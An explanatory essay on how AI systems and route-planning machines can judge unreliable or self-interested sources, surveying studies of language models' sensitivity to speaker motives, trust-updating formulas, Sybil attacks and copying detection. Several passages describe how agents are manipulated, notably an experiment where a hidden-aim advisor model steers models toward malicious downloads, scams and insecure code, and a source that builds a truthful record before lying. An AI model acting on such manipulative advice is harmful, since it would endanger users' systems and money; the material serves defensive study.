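Language models may discount a source that has something to gain. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy image. They then saw another player's estimate, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had "spied." Both models shifted their estimates more toward spied answers than toward advice, as people do, and shifted more when the players shared a reward than when they competed.

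The second experiment used recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. The person recommending ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and the reward for recommending varied too. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational listener based on research on people, including *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025). That listener assumes that a speaker cares about

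λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. It then works backward from the recommendation. A friend with nothing to gain would recommend only a good product, while a stranger on a large commission would recommend a bad one too. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.91 with the rational listener's. Models that reasoned at length did worse, with o1 at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 0.3.

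In the third experiment, models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlation fell below 0.2 for every model. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31, and they did worse on longer transcripts. These figures may make the models look more gullible than they are. The rational listener's predictions came from each model's own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal. Every segment was a paid advertisement, so motives probably varied much less than in the second experiment, and a model that distrusted all 300 equally could have scored near zero.

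Newer models still act on advice from sources with their own motives. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, picking the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an advisor that knew the right answer and had a hidden aim, either to help or to harm.

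Working alone, the models succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Harmful advice cut that by about 41 percentage points. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could tell good advice from bad but often didn't use that judgment when they acted. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley's models accepted statistics that they could fault in isolation.

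Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning the model that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the work into separate queries. One query extracts the advised action, another rates where that action leads without seeing the advisor's message, and a third picks an action with no advice at all. The harness uses the rating to update its trust in the advisor, and follows the advice only if that trust exceeds the model's estimated ability to do the task alone. Their averages imply roughly these success rates:

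| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

By these figures, the harness keeps about 3 points of a 20-point gain from good advice, although Robinson and colleagues say it largely keeps the benefit. With the harness, the models did about as well as they had done alone, whichever advisor they had. This follows from the formula, in which trust starts at 0.5. For a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time alone, the harness follows a single piece of advice only if it scores at least about 0.9, and helpful advice averaged only 0.54.

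If every success counts equally, the cautious harness does better than no safeguard only when at least about a third of advisors mean harm. The threshold is lower if following bad advice does more damage than failing the task, as it would on the malicious websites, one of which wiped the researchers' test system. These estimates are rough because there were only 24 tasks, and only four involved websites.

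## Learning from a source's record

Even if a machine can't discover what a source wants, it may be able to count how often the source is right, provided the answers arrive later. For example, a route planner can use a truck's position signal to check whether a bridge that the road department's page lists as open really is. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this an outcome-based strategy. They point out that it treats the outcome as certain, although people infer even a pregnancy from indirect evidence, first a belly and later a baby. A position signal can also be wrong, but far less often than the page and for unrelated reasons, so the planner can reasonably score the page against it.

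### Counting right answers

Suppose one traffic service has been right on 18 of 20 reports and a new one on 2 of 2. By raw percentages the new service leads by 100 to 90, which gives two answers far too much credit. A better estimate treats the source's reliability *r* as an unknown number that, before the first answer, could equally well lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability that the next answer is right is then

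(right + 1) / (total + 2)

This formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, follows from a picture of points on a line:

1. Pick *r* at random on a line from 0 to 1. For each answer, pick another point at random, and count the answer as right if its point falls below *r*. Each answer then has probability *r* of being right.
2. After 20 answers the line holds 21 points, including *r*, and they divide it into 22 gaps.
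3. If 18 answers were right, 18 points lie below *r*, so 19 of the gaps do.
4. The machine knows the order of the points but not their positions, so the next point is equally likely to fall into any gap. It falls below *r* with probability 19/22.

The older service therefore gets 0.86, while the new one gets 3/4, or 0.75. The older service's estimate is also much more certain. The chance that the new service is right less than half the time is one in eight, compared with about one in 9,000 for the older service.

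A different default can reverse the order. If the designer sets default trust at 0.9 and gives it the weight of ten earlier answers, the formula becomes (right + 9)/(total + 10), and the new service leads, 0.92 to 0.90. The default matters less as the record grows. For a source that was right on 180 of 200 reports, both formulas give about 0.90.

A single tally isn't enough because a source's "closed" reports can be much weaker evidence than its "open" reports, as with the dispatcher. The planner also needs to learn how often the page lists the bridge as closed when it is open. This is hard because, if the planner avoids the bridge after every "closed" notice, it never learns which notices were false. It has to send a truck to check now and then, or get the answer from a driver who is passing anyway.

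### Following the best of several sources

Laplace's rule assumes that *r* stays the same from one answer to the next. A source that changes, or that chooses when to be wrong, breaks this assumption. The multiplicative weights method does not require it.

Suppose ten sources each recommend a route every morning for 1,000 mornings. By evening the machine learns how bad each recommendation was, on a scale from 0 for no loss to 1 for the worst possible. The machine then proceeds as follows:

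1. It gives every source a weight of 1.
2. Each morning it picks one source at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follows that source's advice.
3. Each evening it scores the advice of all ten sources, including the nine it didn't follow.
4. It multiplies each source's weight by e^(−0.136 × loss). A source that was completely wrong loses about 13 percent of its weight, and one that was right loses nothing.

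A source that makes 10 more errors than the best source ends up with about a quarter of the best source's weight, and one that makes 50 more ends up with about a thousandth.

The machine's expected total loss exceeds that of the best source by at most √(1,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 34. To see why, write η for the rate 0.136, *L* for the machine's expected total loss and *B* for the best source's total loss. On a morning when the machine expects to lose *m*, the ten weights together fall to at most e^(−η*m* + η²/8) of their previous sum, because the machine expects a large loss only when much of the weight is on sources that are about to lose some. After 1,000 mornings the sum is therefore at most 10 × e^(−η*L* + 1,000η²/8). But it can't be smaller than the best source's own weight, which is e^(−η*B*). Comparing the two gives

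*L* ≤ *B* + (ln 10)/η + 1,000η/8

The last two terms are each about 17. The first comes from not knowing at the start which source is best, and the second comes from reacting to errors that may be uninformative. A faster rate would shrink the first term but enlarge the second.

The guarantee holds whatever the sources do, even if they collude and know their weights, as long as they can't foresee the machine's random pick. The pick must be random. If the machine always followed the source with the best record, the ten sources could arrange for the current leader to be wrong each morning and the rest to be right. The machine would then be wrong 1,000 times, while each source would be wrong only about 100 times. With multiplicative weights, the machine's expected number of errors would be at most about 134.

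The guarantee compares the machine only with its best source. If all ten sources do no better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, the machine will also be wrong about half the time. A reliably wrong source is more useful, because the machine can add the opposite of each source's advice as ten more sources. This raises the bound only from 34 to about 39. If outcomes never come in, the weights never change and the machine keeps picking at random.

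The bound also scales with the worst possible loss. If most bad mornings cost $10 but one could cost $10,000, the bound only guarantees that the machine will stay within about $340,000 of the best source's total loss.

### When a good record misleads

A source's record is evidence of how reliable the source is on similar questions. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far language models apply such a record to other kinds of questions. Six models read about an invented village where two people forecast the river level each week. A log listed 20 forecasts by each person beside the outcomes. One person was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true when one of the two endorsed it.

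If both river levels were equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule gives the better forecaster an 86 percent chance of being right on a new forecast and the other a 50 percent chance, a gap of 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar gap of about 38 points. The other models' gaps ranged from about 16 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 41 for Qwen3.5-27B.

The models also rated explanations of village events, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points on natural causes and less than 6 on spiritual ones. This could be partly because the models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with. But when Guan had the models answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the difference disappeared only in Qwen.

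Guan stresses the boundary between natural and spiritual claims, but the better forecaster's advantage on natural claims seems more worrying for a standalone machine. Skill at forecasting a river is only slight evidence of knowing what causes a fever. Yet GPT-5 favored the better forecaster by 20 points on questions about natural causes and 19 on the river itself, and DeepSeek-V3 did so by 30 and 29. Llama gave the record almost no weight except on new forecasts, which may have been the most sensible response of the six here.

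How the forecaster claimed to make predictions also mattered. When the better forecaster claimed to hear from a river spirit instead of reading a marked post, the advantage on natural causes fell by roughly 5 to 18 points, even though the log was the same. A machine has some reason to ask how a source gets its answers, because the method determines which other questions the source can answer, although reading a marked post doesn't tell a forecaster about fevers either.

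A record can also mislead because the source built it for that purpose. Suppose a ferry company runs an anonymous traffic page, posts accurate reports for months, and then announces a false bridge closure on the busiest day of the year. Such a plan pays if

*p* × *G* > *n* × *c* + *V*

where *G* is the gain if the machine believes the lie, *p* is the chance that it does, *n* is the number of truthful reports the source posts first, *c* is the cost of each, and *V* is what the source could have earned by staying honest afterward. If 1,000 truthful reports cost 2 cents each, the record costs $20. Let *V* be $100 in advertising. If the lie would divert 300 trucks worth $5 each and has an even chance of working, the company expects $750 from it, so the betrayal pays easily. Once the record exists, its cost is spent, and the source has only to compare *p* × *G* with *V*. An honest page can therefore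 become a dangerous one when somebody buys it.

More true reports on small matters don't help identify a source that is waiting to lie about a large one. Suppose one page in ten belongs to such a deceiver, the rest are honest, and both kinds are always right on small matters. A true report on a small matter is then equally likely from either kind, so after 1,000 of them the chance that the page belongs to a deceiver is still one in ten. Laplace's rule would give the next report a 99.9 percent chance of being true, even on a large matter, because it treats large and small matters alike. If honest pages sometimes make mistakes, a perfect record is slightly suspicious, since a deceiver has more reason to be careful.

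The planner can protect itself by limiting how much a source could gain by betraying it. If the planner diverts only 20 trucks until one of them has confirmed the closure, *G* falls to $100 and the expected gain to $50, which is less than the $120 it is weighed against. This works for the ferry company because the planner can estimate the company's profit, but it is harder with a source whose aims are unknown.

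### Updating trust without answers

Often a hearer never finds out whether a claim was true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the documentation of a simulation model, gives the example of a criminal trial, where a court usually has to judge its witnesses without definite evidence of who was right. The hearer can then judge a source by whether it agrees with what the hearer already believes. If someone tells you that the earth is flat, you should believe it slightly more and trust that person much less.

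The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this idea into a model, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out and tested. The machine has a probability *p* for the claim and an average trust *t*, its current estimate of the source's reliability. When the source asserts the claim, the machine's new probability is

*t* × *p* / [*t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*)]

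This is Bayes' rule with *t* in place of a known reliability. To revise its trust, the machine scores the report much as before. Because the report could be right or wrong, the machine averages the two possible scores, weighting each by its updated probability.

Suppose the planner's trust in a page starts at 2/3, and would rise to 3/4 after a right answer or fall to 1/2 after a wrong one. The planner puts the probability of a closure at 20 percent, then raises it to 33 percent when the page reports "closed." That is also the probability that the page was right, so trust becomes 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.58.

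Problems arise when the page repeats the same report. If the planner starts out 50 percent sure that the bridge is closed, three reports of "closed" make it 90 percent sure and raise its trust in the page to 0.75, though it has checked nothing. If it starts at 20 percent, six reports raise its belief to 48 percent but lower its trust in the page to just below 0.5. From the seventh report on, each "closed" makes it more confident that the bridge is open and that the page is unreliable.

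That reversal occurs because the model takes a shortcut, revising belief and trust separately after each report and ignoring the connection the reports create between them. If the bridge is closed, the page has been right every time. Merdes and colleagues note that the shortcut makes the result depend on the order of the reports, which it shouldn't. With the same starting trust, a machine that kept the connection would multiply its odds that the bridge is closed by *n* + 1 after *n* reports of "closed." Seven reports would raise its belief from 20 percent to 67 percent, with no reversal. Merdes and colleagues object that the revised trust here plays no part in judging further reports on the same claim, though it would still be useful when the source reported on a new claim.

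An honest source describing a closed bridge posts the same notices as a consistent liar describing an open one. Without outside evidence, no calculation can distinguish the two, so the machine can rely only on its starting assumptions.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to measure the effect on accuracy. An agent following Olsson's model received ten reports on one claim from a single source, updating its trust in the source as it went. It started with trust of about 0.66 and no view on the claim. A second agent kept its trust at 0.66 throughout. The source's true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The two agents' final beliefs were about equally accurate, though the updating agent did slightly worse when the source was quite reliable. Neither agent detected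 a source that was usually wrong, although Olsson's model allows for such sources.

Telling the agents how often claims of that kind are true helped somewhat. The updating agent then coped better with sources that were usually wrong and estimated reliability better, especially when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. But Merdes and colleagues found that in those extreme cases the agent relied so heavily on the frequency it had been given that it practically ignored the reports.

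Von Sydow and colleagues, who had called the earlier results "disastrous," later found that updating trust had a partial benefit in groups of 50 agents that shared their conclusions. When sources were reliable, groups that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than groups that kept it fixed. When sources were right only two-thirds of the time, the fixed-trust groups later overtook the updating groups, because some of the updating groups had settled into opposed camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for the opposite claim.

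### How a closed loop shuts out other evidence

A machine that reads mainly one source can go further wrong. In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) consider a learner that follows a single body of testimony, such as a news channel, released in installments. The learner starts 60 percent confident in a favorable view of the channel and 40 percent in an unfavorable one. Each installment has a probability of 0.8 if the favorable view is right and 0.2 if the unfavorable one is, so it multiplies the odds of the favorable view by four. Over three installments, the learner's confidence in that view rises from 60 percent to 86, then 96, then 99. Asher and Hunter stress that this can happen even if the later installments only repeat the earlier ones.

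Their learner also assumes that the channel's coverage is complete, so the more it trusts the channel, the more it doubts anything the channel doesn't mention. As its trust approaches certainty, its belief in reports found only elsewhere approaches zero. They call the result interpretive blindness, meaning that the learner cannot learn anything supported only by a rival source, even if that source is right.

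A designer can reject the assumptions behind both steps. A repeated story isn't new evidence about the channel, so a learner that recognized the repetition would have stopped at 86 percent. A channel's silence is evidence against a claim only if the channel would have covered it. Asher and Hunter defend their assumptions as reasonable for a learner with limited time, which has to stick to a few sources. They also argue that higher-level rules for judging sources may not help, because some sources can answer any objection, just as a skillful climate denier can always find a way to undercut a careful study. The truck's position signal is useful here because the channel's arguments can't change it.

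### What people learn from imperfect answers

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) studied how well people learn about misleading sources when they get some feedback. Participants imagined living on a planet where, in each round, either a blue or a green policy was better. A news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed blue, and the participants chose a policy and rated their confidence. Nobody told them what kinds of station they would meet. The table gives each station's habits and what a listener who knew those habits should conclude, by Bayes' rule, when three of the five experts endorse blue.

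| Station | Chance that an expert endorses blue when blue is better | Same when green is better | Probability that blue is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Biased toward blue | 0.9 | 0.5 | 19% |

If the biased station endorses blue only three times out of five, that is evidence for green, because on days when blue is better, the station nearly always endorses it four or five times.

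In one version of the task, participants saw after every round which policy had been better, and in another they saw only a noisy hint. People generally learned to tell the stations apart and respond accordingly, roughly as a Bayesian learner would, although they began by assuming that a station was helpful. With noisy feedback they still learned, but they struggled to detect bias. One likely reason is that detecting bias requires keeping separate tallies for blue days and green days, and with a noisy hint people often count a round in the wrong tally.

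People in this task could therefore detect false information from a source when the simulated agents couldn't, because people also got hints, though noisy ones, that didn't come from that source. A standalone machine may be able to do the same without a full answer key, as long as its occasional checks are right more often than not and don't depend on the source.

### Whether language models use a record

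In an early study, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model may come to learn more from reliable sources during training without anyone instructing it to. Three studies from 2026 bear on the separate issue of whether models weigh sources properly when they answer a question.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested reputations instead of records. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a news outlet had given a figure that was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them. A model that weighs reliability should change its answer more when the outlet is more reliable.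 On matched questions, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models responded about twice as much to popularity, though that effect was also tiny. Newer and larger models were better at telling true figures from false ones, but no better at weighing outlets.

Part of the problem is that the models didn't use the information they had. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate an outlet before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with professional ratings, and the changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The test may be a little harsh, however, because an outlet that slants its political coverage may still be right about a trivia question, and the good outlets in the experiment were wrong as often as the bad ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5.

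Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models a record of peers' answers to past questions. A model saw five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then both peers' answers to a new question. As the paper defines it, the record leaves out the correct answers, so the model has to work out who was right. This is trust based on agreement with one's own beliefs, under favorable conditions, since the model may be able to solve some of the old problems.

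To test whether models relied on the record, Zhou and colleagues switched the peers' roles in the final round, so that the previously good peer was wrong and the bad one was right. A model that relied on the record should then fail. The scores of two small models, trained with rewards for correct final answers, barely changed. One scored 86.5 percent on mathematics problems before the switch and 81.1 percent after it. The models were largely ignoring the record and judging the new answers on their apparent merits. But they still relied heavily on their peers. When both peers were wrong, the same model's score fell to 48.7 percent.

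The remedy was to split the task in two. First the model sees only the record and writes a profile of each peer. Then it sees the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles, but not the record. With an added reward for naming the reliable peer, a small model reached 100 percent, always finding and following the peer that was always right. Larger models also improved, without further training. Gemini 3 Pro went from 90 to 100 percent on 40 science questions where three of its four peers gave subtly wrong answers. But in the comparison runs, the larger models had no record at all, so their gains may come partly from having one rather than from the two steps.

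A model that does use a source's record can be misled when the source changes. With the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40 percent when the peers switched roles. The small models were protected from this because they ignored the record. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good history may later fail or come under malicious control.

A machine also has to turn what it learns about a source into a decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners over three stages. The rules give every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best action at each point. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 97 percent of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57 to 82 percent.

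Some models changed their behavior in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a partner's success and a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. Giving models the exact probabilities of their partners' reliability didn't consistently help. With this information, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors in a subset of scenarios but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right.

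Models often ran tests that weren't worth running. Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip testing. In one of those 29, the test added 0.30 to the loss and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

The same model overlooked information that was a by-product of ordinary work. In a scenario much like the truck planner's, two advisers each propose a route. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first, 1.837 compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three stages, the expected cost is 8.68 when the model starts with one adviser and 9.28 when it starts with both. Across 15 scenarios with this structure, Sol chose the more informative option every time, Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Yet in seven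 matched scenarios where the same kind of information was sold as an audit, Sonnet 5 always bought it.

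## When agreement among sources is evidence

A machine that can't check a report can still look for other sources that confirm it. Suppose a route planner starts at even odds that a bridge is closed, then finds three traffic pages that each say it is. Each page is right 80 percent of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the pages are independent, the planner can multiply the ratios to get 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises its belief to 64/65, or 98.5 percent. But if the other two pages copied the first, they would have said "closed" whenever it did, so their reports add no evidence. The combined ratio is still 4, and the planner's belief should stay at the 80 percent justified by the first report.

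Sources are independent if, once we know whether a fact is true, learning what one source reported about it doesn't change the probability of another's report. Bovens and Hartmann (2000) formalize independence this way in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. Independent pages can still agree most of the time, because they describe the same bridge. How strongly their agreement counts as evidence depends on whether the other pages would also have listed the bridge as closed on a day when the first page did so wrongly.

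Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the other two pages has a 50 percent chance of being copied from the first page and is otherwise based on an independent check of the bridge. If the first page is right, each of the others gives the same answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If the first page is wrong, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Each matching report therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, and the planner should be 90 percent confident in the shared answer.

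Sources can also be dependent without copying one another. Suppose a hundred pages exactly reproduce the county's works schedule, which lists an open bridge as closed one day in twenty. All hundred pages will be wrong on the same days, so their combined likelihood ratio for a closure can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, and a thousand more such pages wouldn't raise it.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two independent sources, each right 60 percent of the time, give the same year for a bridge's opening, and a source that is right 95 percent of the time gives a different year. If there are ten equally likely wrong years, each weaker source is 15 times as likely (0.6/0.04) to give that year if it is correct than if some other particular year is. For the two together, the ratio is 15 × 15, or 225. The stronger source's ratio is 190 (0.95/0.005), so the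 planner should lean slightly toward the pair. On a yes-or-no question, the ratio would be only 2.25 for the pair and 19 for the stronger source, so the planner should side with the stronger source.

Reports can support each other even if they don't make the same claim. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a search for a murder victim's body on a map of Tokyo with 100 equally likely squares. One witness says the body is somewhere in squares 41 to 60, and another says squares 51 to 70. Suppose each witness would give their report with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The probability that the body is in the ten squares both witnesses named then rises from 10 percent to 52 percent. If the witnesses had named squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, the overlap would still be ten squares, but the probability would rise to 62.5 percent. It would be higher because a body outside the overlap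 would almost always mean that both witnesses were wrong, not just one.

### Shared mistakes

A machine can often detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful writers will naturally agree on what is true, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong date. The error model in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) can be used to calculate how strong this evidence is. In the model, a source with accuracy *A* gives each of *n* possible wrong answers with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The table compares independence with constant copying for two sites that are each right 80 percent of the time, with ten possible wrong answers.

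| What the two sites say | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio in favor of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner starts with a 1 percent probability that one of two sites copies the other, a single shared mistake raises it to 34 percent, and two raise it to 96 percent. A shared mistake on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence, favoring copying by just 5 to 1, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Popular mistakes are also weaker evidence, because two writers could easily make them separately. Dong and colleagues describe a variant that allows for this by using how often each answer appears instead of assuming that all wrong answers are equally common.

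To use this method, the planner has to identify which answers are wrong. It can look at claims it has checked, or claims where two sites agree with each other but contradict many others. Neither approach works if every source has copied the same mistake. A shared mistake also doesn't show which site copied the other, though the dates on the pages may.

### One author behind many pages

Someone who wants to deceive a machine can fake agreement, for example by posing as many different sources, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are different parties. If no trusted authority certifies identities, the computer can only test the strangers itself or rely on parties it has already accepted.

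One way to test whether strangers are separate parties is to give them all a hard puzzle at the same moment, assuming one party can't solve many at once. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten. If the puzzles come at different times, it can solve them one after another and pass as any number. Vouching is no safer, because if newcomers need five participants to vouch for them, someone with five false identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, these attacks are always possible "except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions."

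Web pages are even easier to fake, since readers don't make their owners solve puzzles. The ferry company could put up thirty traffic pages for very little money. The table shows how confident the planner should be in "closed" when every page it finds reports it, if the planner starts from even odds and each honest page is right 80 percent of the time. The last column allows a 1 percent chance that one party runs all the pages and would post "closed" whether or not it was true.

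| Pages that say "closed" | Belief if all are surely independent | Belief with a 1% chance of a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 68% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 53% |

After the fourth page, each additional page that agrees makes the closure less believable. Thirty honest pages that are each right 80 percent of the time would all be right only about once in 800 days, whereas a single owner of thirty pages can make them agree every day. Under these assumptions, 24 pages saying "closed" and six saying "open" would be far better evidence of a closure than thirty saying "closed." A faker could exploit this by letting a few pages disagree. The planner would do better to count only pages that it can show have separate owners, for instance through web addresses that only government bodies can register.

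### The two-thirds threshold

Computer science has a famous threshold for how many members of a group must be honest, but it applies to a different problem. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. They looked for a procedure that guarantees two things:

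- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that, with unsigned messages, a procedure can guarantee that the loyal generals agree on a plan only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least four generals to tolerate one traitor, and at least seven to tolerate two.

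To see why three generals aren't enough, suppose the commander tells Ann to attack, and Ben tells Ann that his order was to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Ann can't tell which. If Ben is lying, the commander is loyal and Ann has to attack, so she must attack whenever she hears this. By the same reasoning, Ben must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, if each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said and then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the two true versions are the majority. If the commander sent mixed orders, all three lieutenants get the same three versions and make the same choice.

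If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to build reliable computers, in which several processors do the same calculation and vote on the result. Their procedure ensures that all the working processors use the same input, but a faulty sensor can still give all of them the same false reading. The two-thirds threshold would matter to fifty route planners that had to act on the same report, perhaps to avoid sending every truck to one ferry. A single planner that only has to find the correct answer needs to know just that more than half of its sources are honest and well informed, because the majority answer is then correct. Either way, the planner has to know who sent each message, because a traitor who uses ten names counts as ten traitors.

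### Finding reliability without an answer key

A machine can also use agreement to learn how reliable its sources are, even if it is never told which answers are correct. Suppose three pages answer the same long series of yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and each page is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. Let *c*₁ be twice the first page's accuracy minus one, so that *c*₁ is 1 if the page is always right, 0 if it does no better than a coin toss, and −1 if it is always wrong.

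Two pages agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, they agree at a rate of

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Let *m*₁₂ be twice this rate minus one. Multiplying out the brackets gives

*m*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1) = *c*₁*c*₂

The same holds for the other pairs, so *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ equals *c*₁² × *c*₂*c*₃. Dividing by *m*₂₃, which is *c*₂*c*₃, leaves

*c*₁² = *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃

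The machine can observe everything on the right-hand side. Suppose pages 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, pages 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and pages 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The three values of *m* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *c*₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and the first page is right 90 percent of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for the second page and 0.4 for the third, so they are right 80 and 70 percent of the time.

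The square root could also be −0.8. Three pages that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three that were right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so the machine has to assume that its sources are mostly better than chance, or check a few answers. Very few checks are needed, because two correct answers from the first page favor 90 percent accuracy over 10 percent by 81 to 1.

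The method also needs many questions. With 10,000, the typical error in the first page's estimated accuracy is just under one percentage point, but with 100 it is about eight points. If any page does no better than a coin toss, the formula fails because it divides zero by zero for at least one of the pages.

Copying does more damage. Suppose page 2 repeats page 1, which is right 90 percent of the time, while page 3 is independent and right 70 percent of the time. Pages 1 and 2 always agree, so *m*₁₂ is 1, and both agree with page 3 equally often. The formula then puts the accuracy of pages 1 and 2 too high, at 100 percent, and that of page 3 too low, at 66 percent.

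Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. If three pages are always right on the easy half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guess on the hard half, each page is right 75 percent of the time, and so is their majority vote. The formula puts the majority at about 85 percent because it assumes that the pages' errors are independent.

A fourth page lets us test for copying. If all four pages are independent, *m*₁₂*m*₃₄, *m*₁₃*m*₂₄ and *m*₁₄*m*₂₃ must be equal, because each is the product of all four values of *c*. If pages 1 and 2 copy each other, the first product will be larger than the other two. But passing the test doesn't prove that the pages are accurate. If all four copy the county's schedule and make occasional typing errors of their own, the three products will match, and the formula will measure how faithfully each page copies the schedule.

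In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method for cases where clinicians record different answers about the same patient. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, estimates each clinician's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. It can handle questions with more than two answers and clinicians who mistake one answer for another more often than the reverse.

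### The Never-Ending Language Learner

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read the web around the clock and collected facts. They relied on the web stating many things repeatedly in different ways. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which began with 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each category and relation came with 10 to 15 examples.

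NELL had four components that proposed new facts. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X," another read lists and tables on web pages, a third used the form of words, and a fourth inferred new facts from old ones. NELL adopted a fact if one component was more than 90 percent confident in it or if several components proposed it with less confidence. Carlson and colleagues wanted components with uncorrelated errors, because the chance that all of them make the same error is then the product of their separate chances of making it. The phrase component similarly treated each additional phrase that supported a fact as halving the remaining doubt, so one phrase gave 50 percent confidence and four gave 94 percent.

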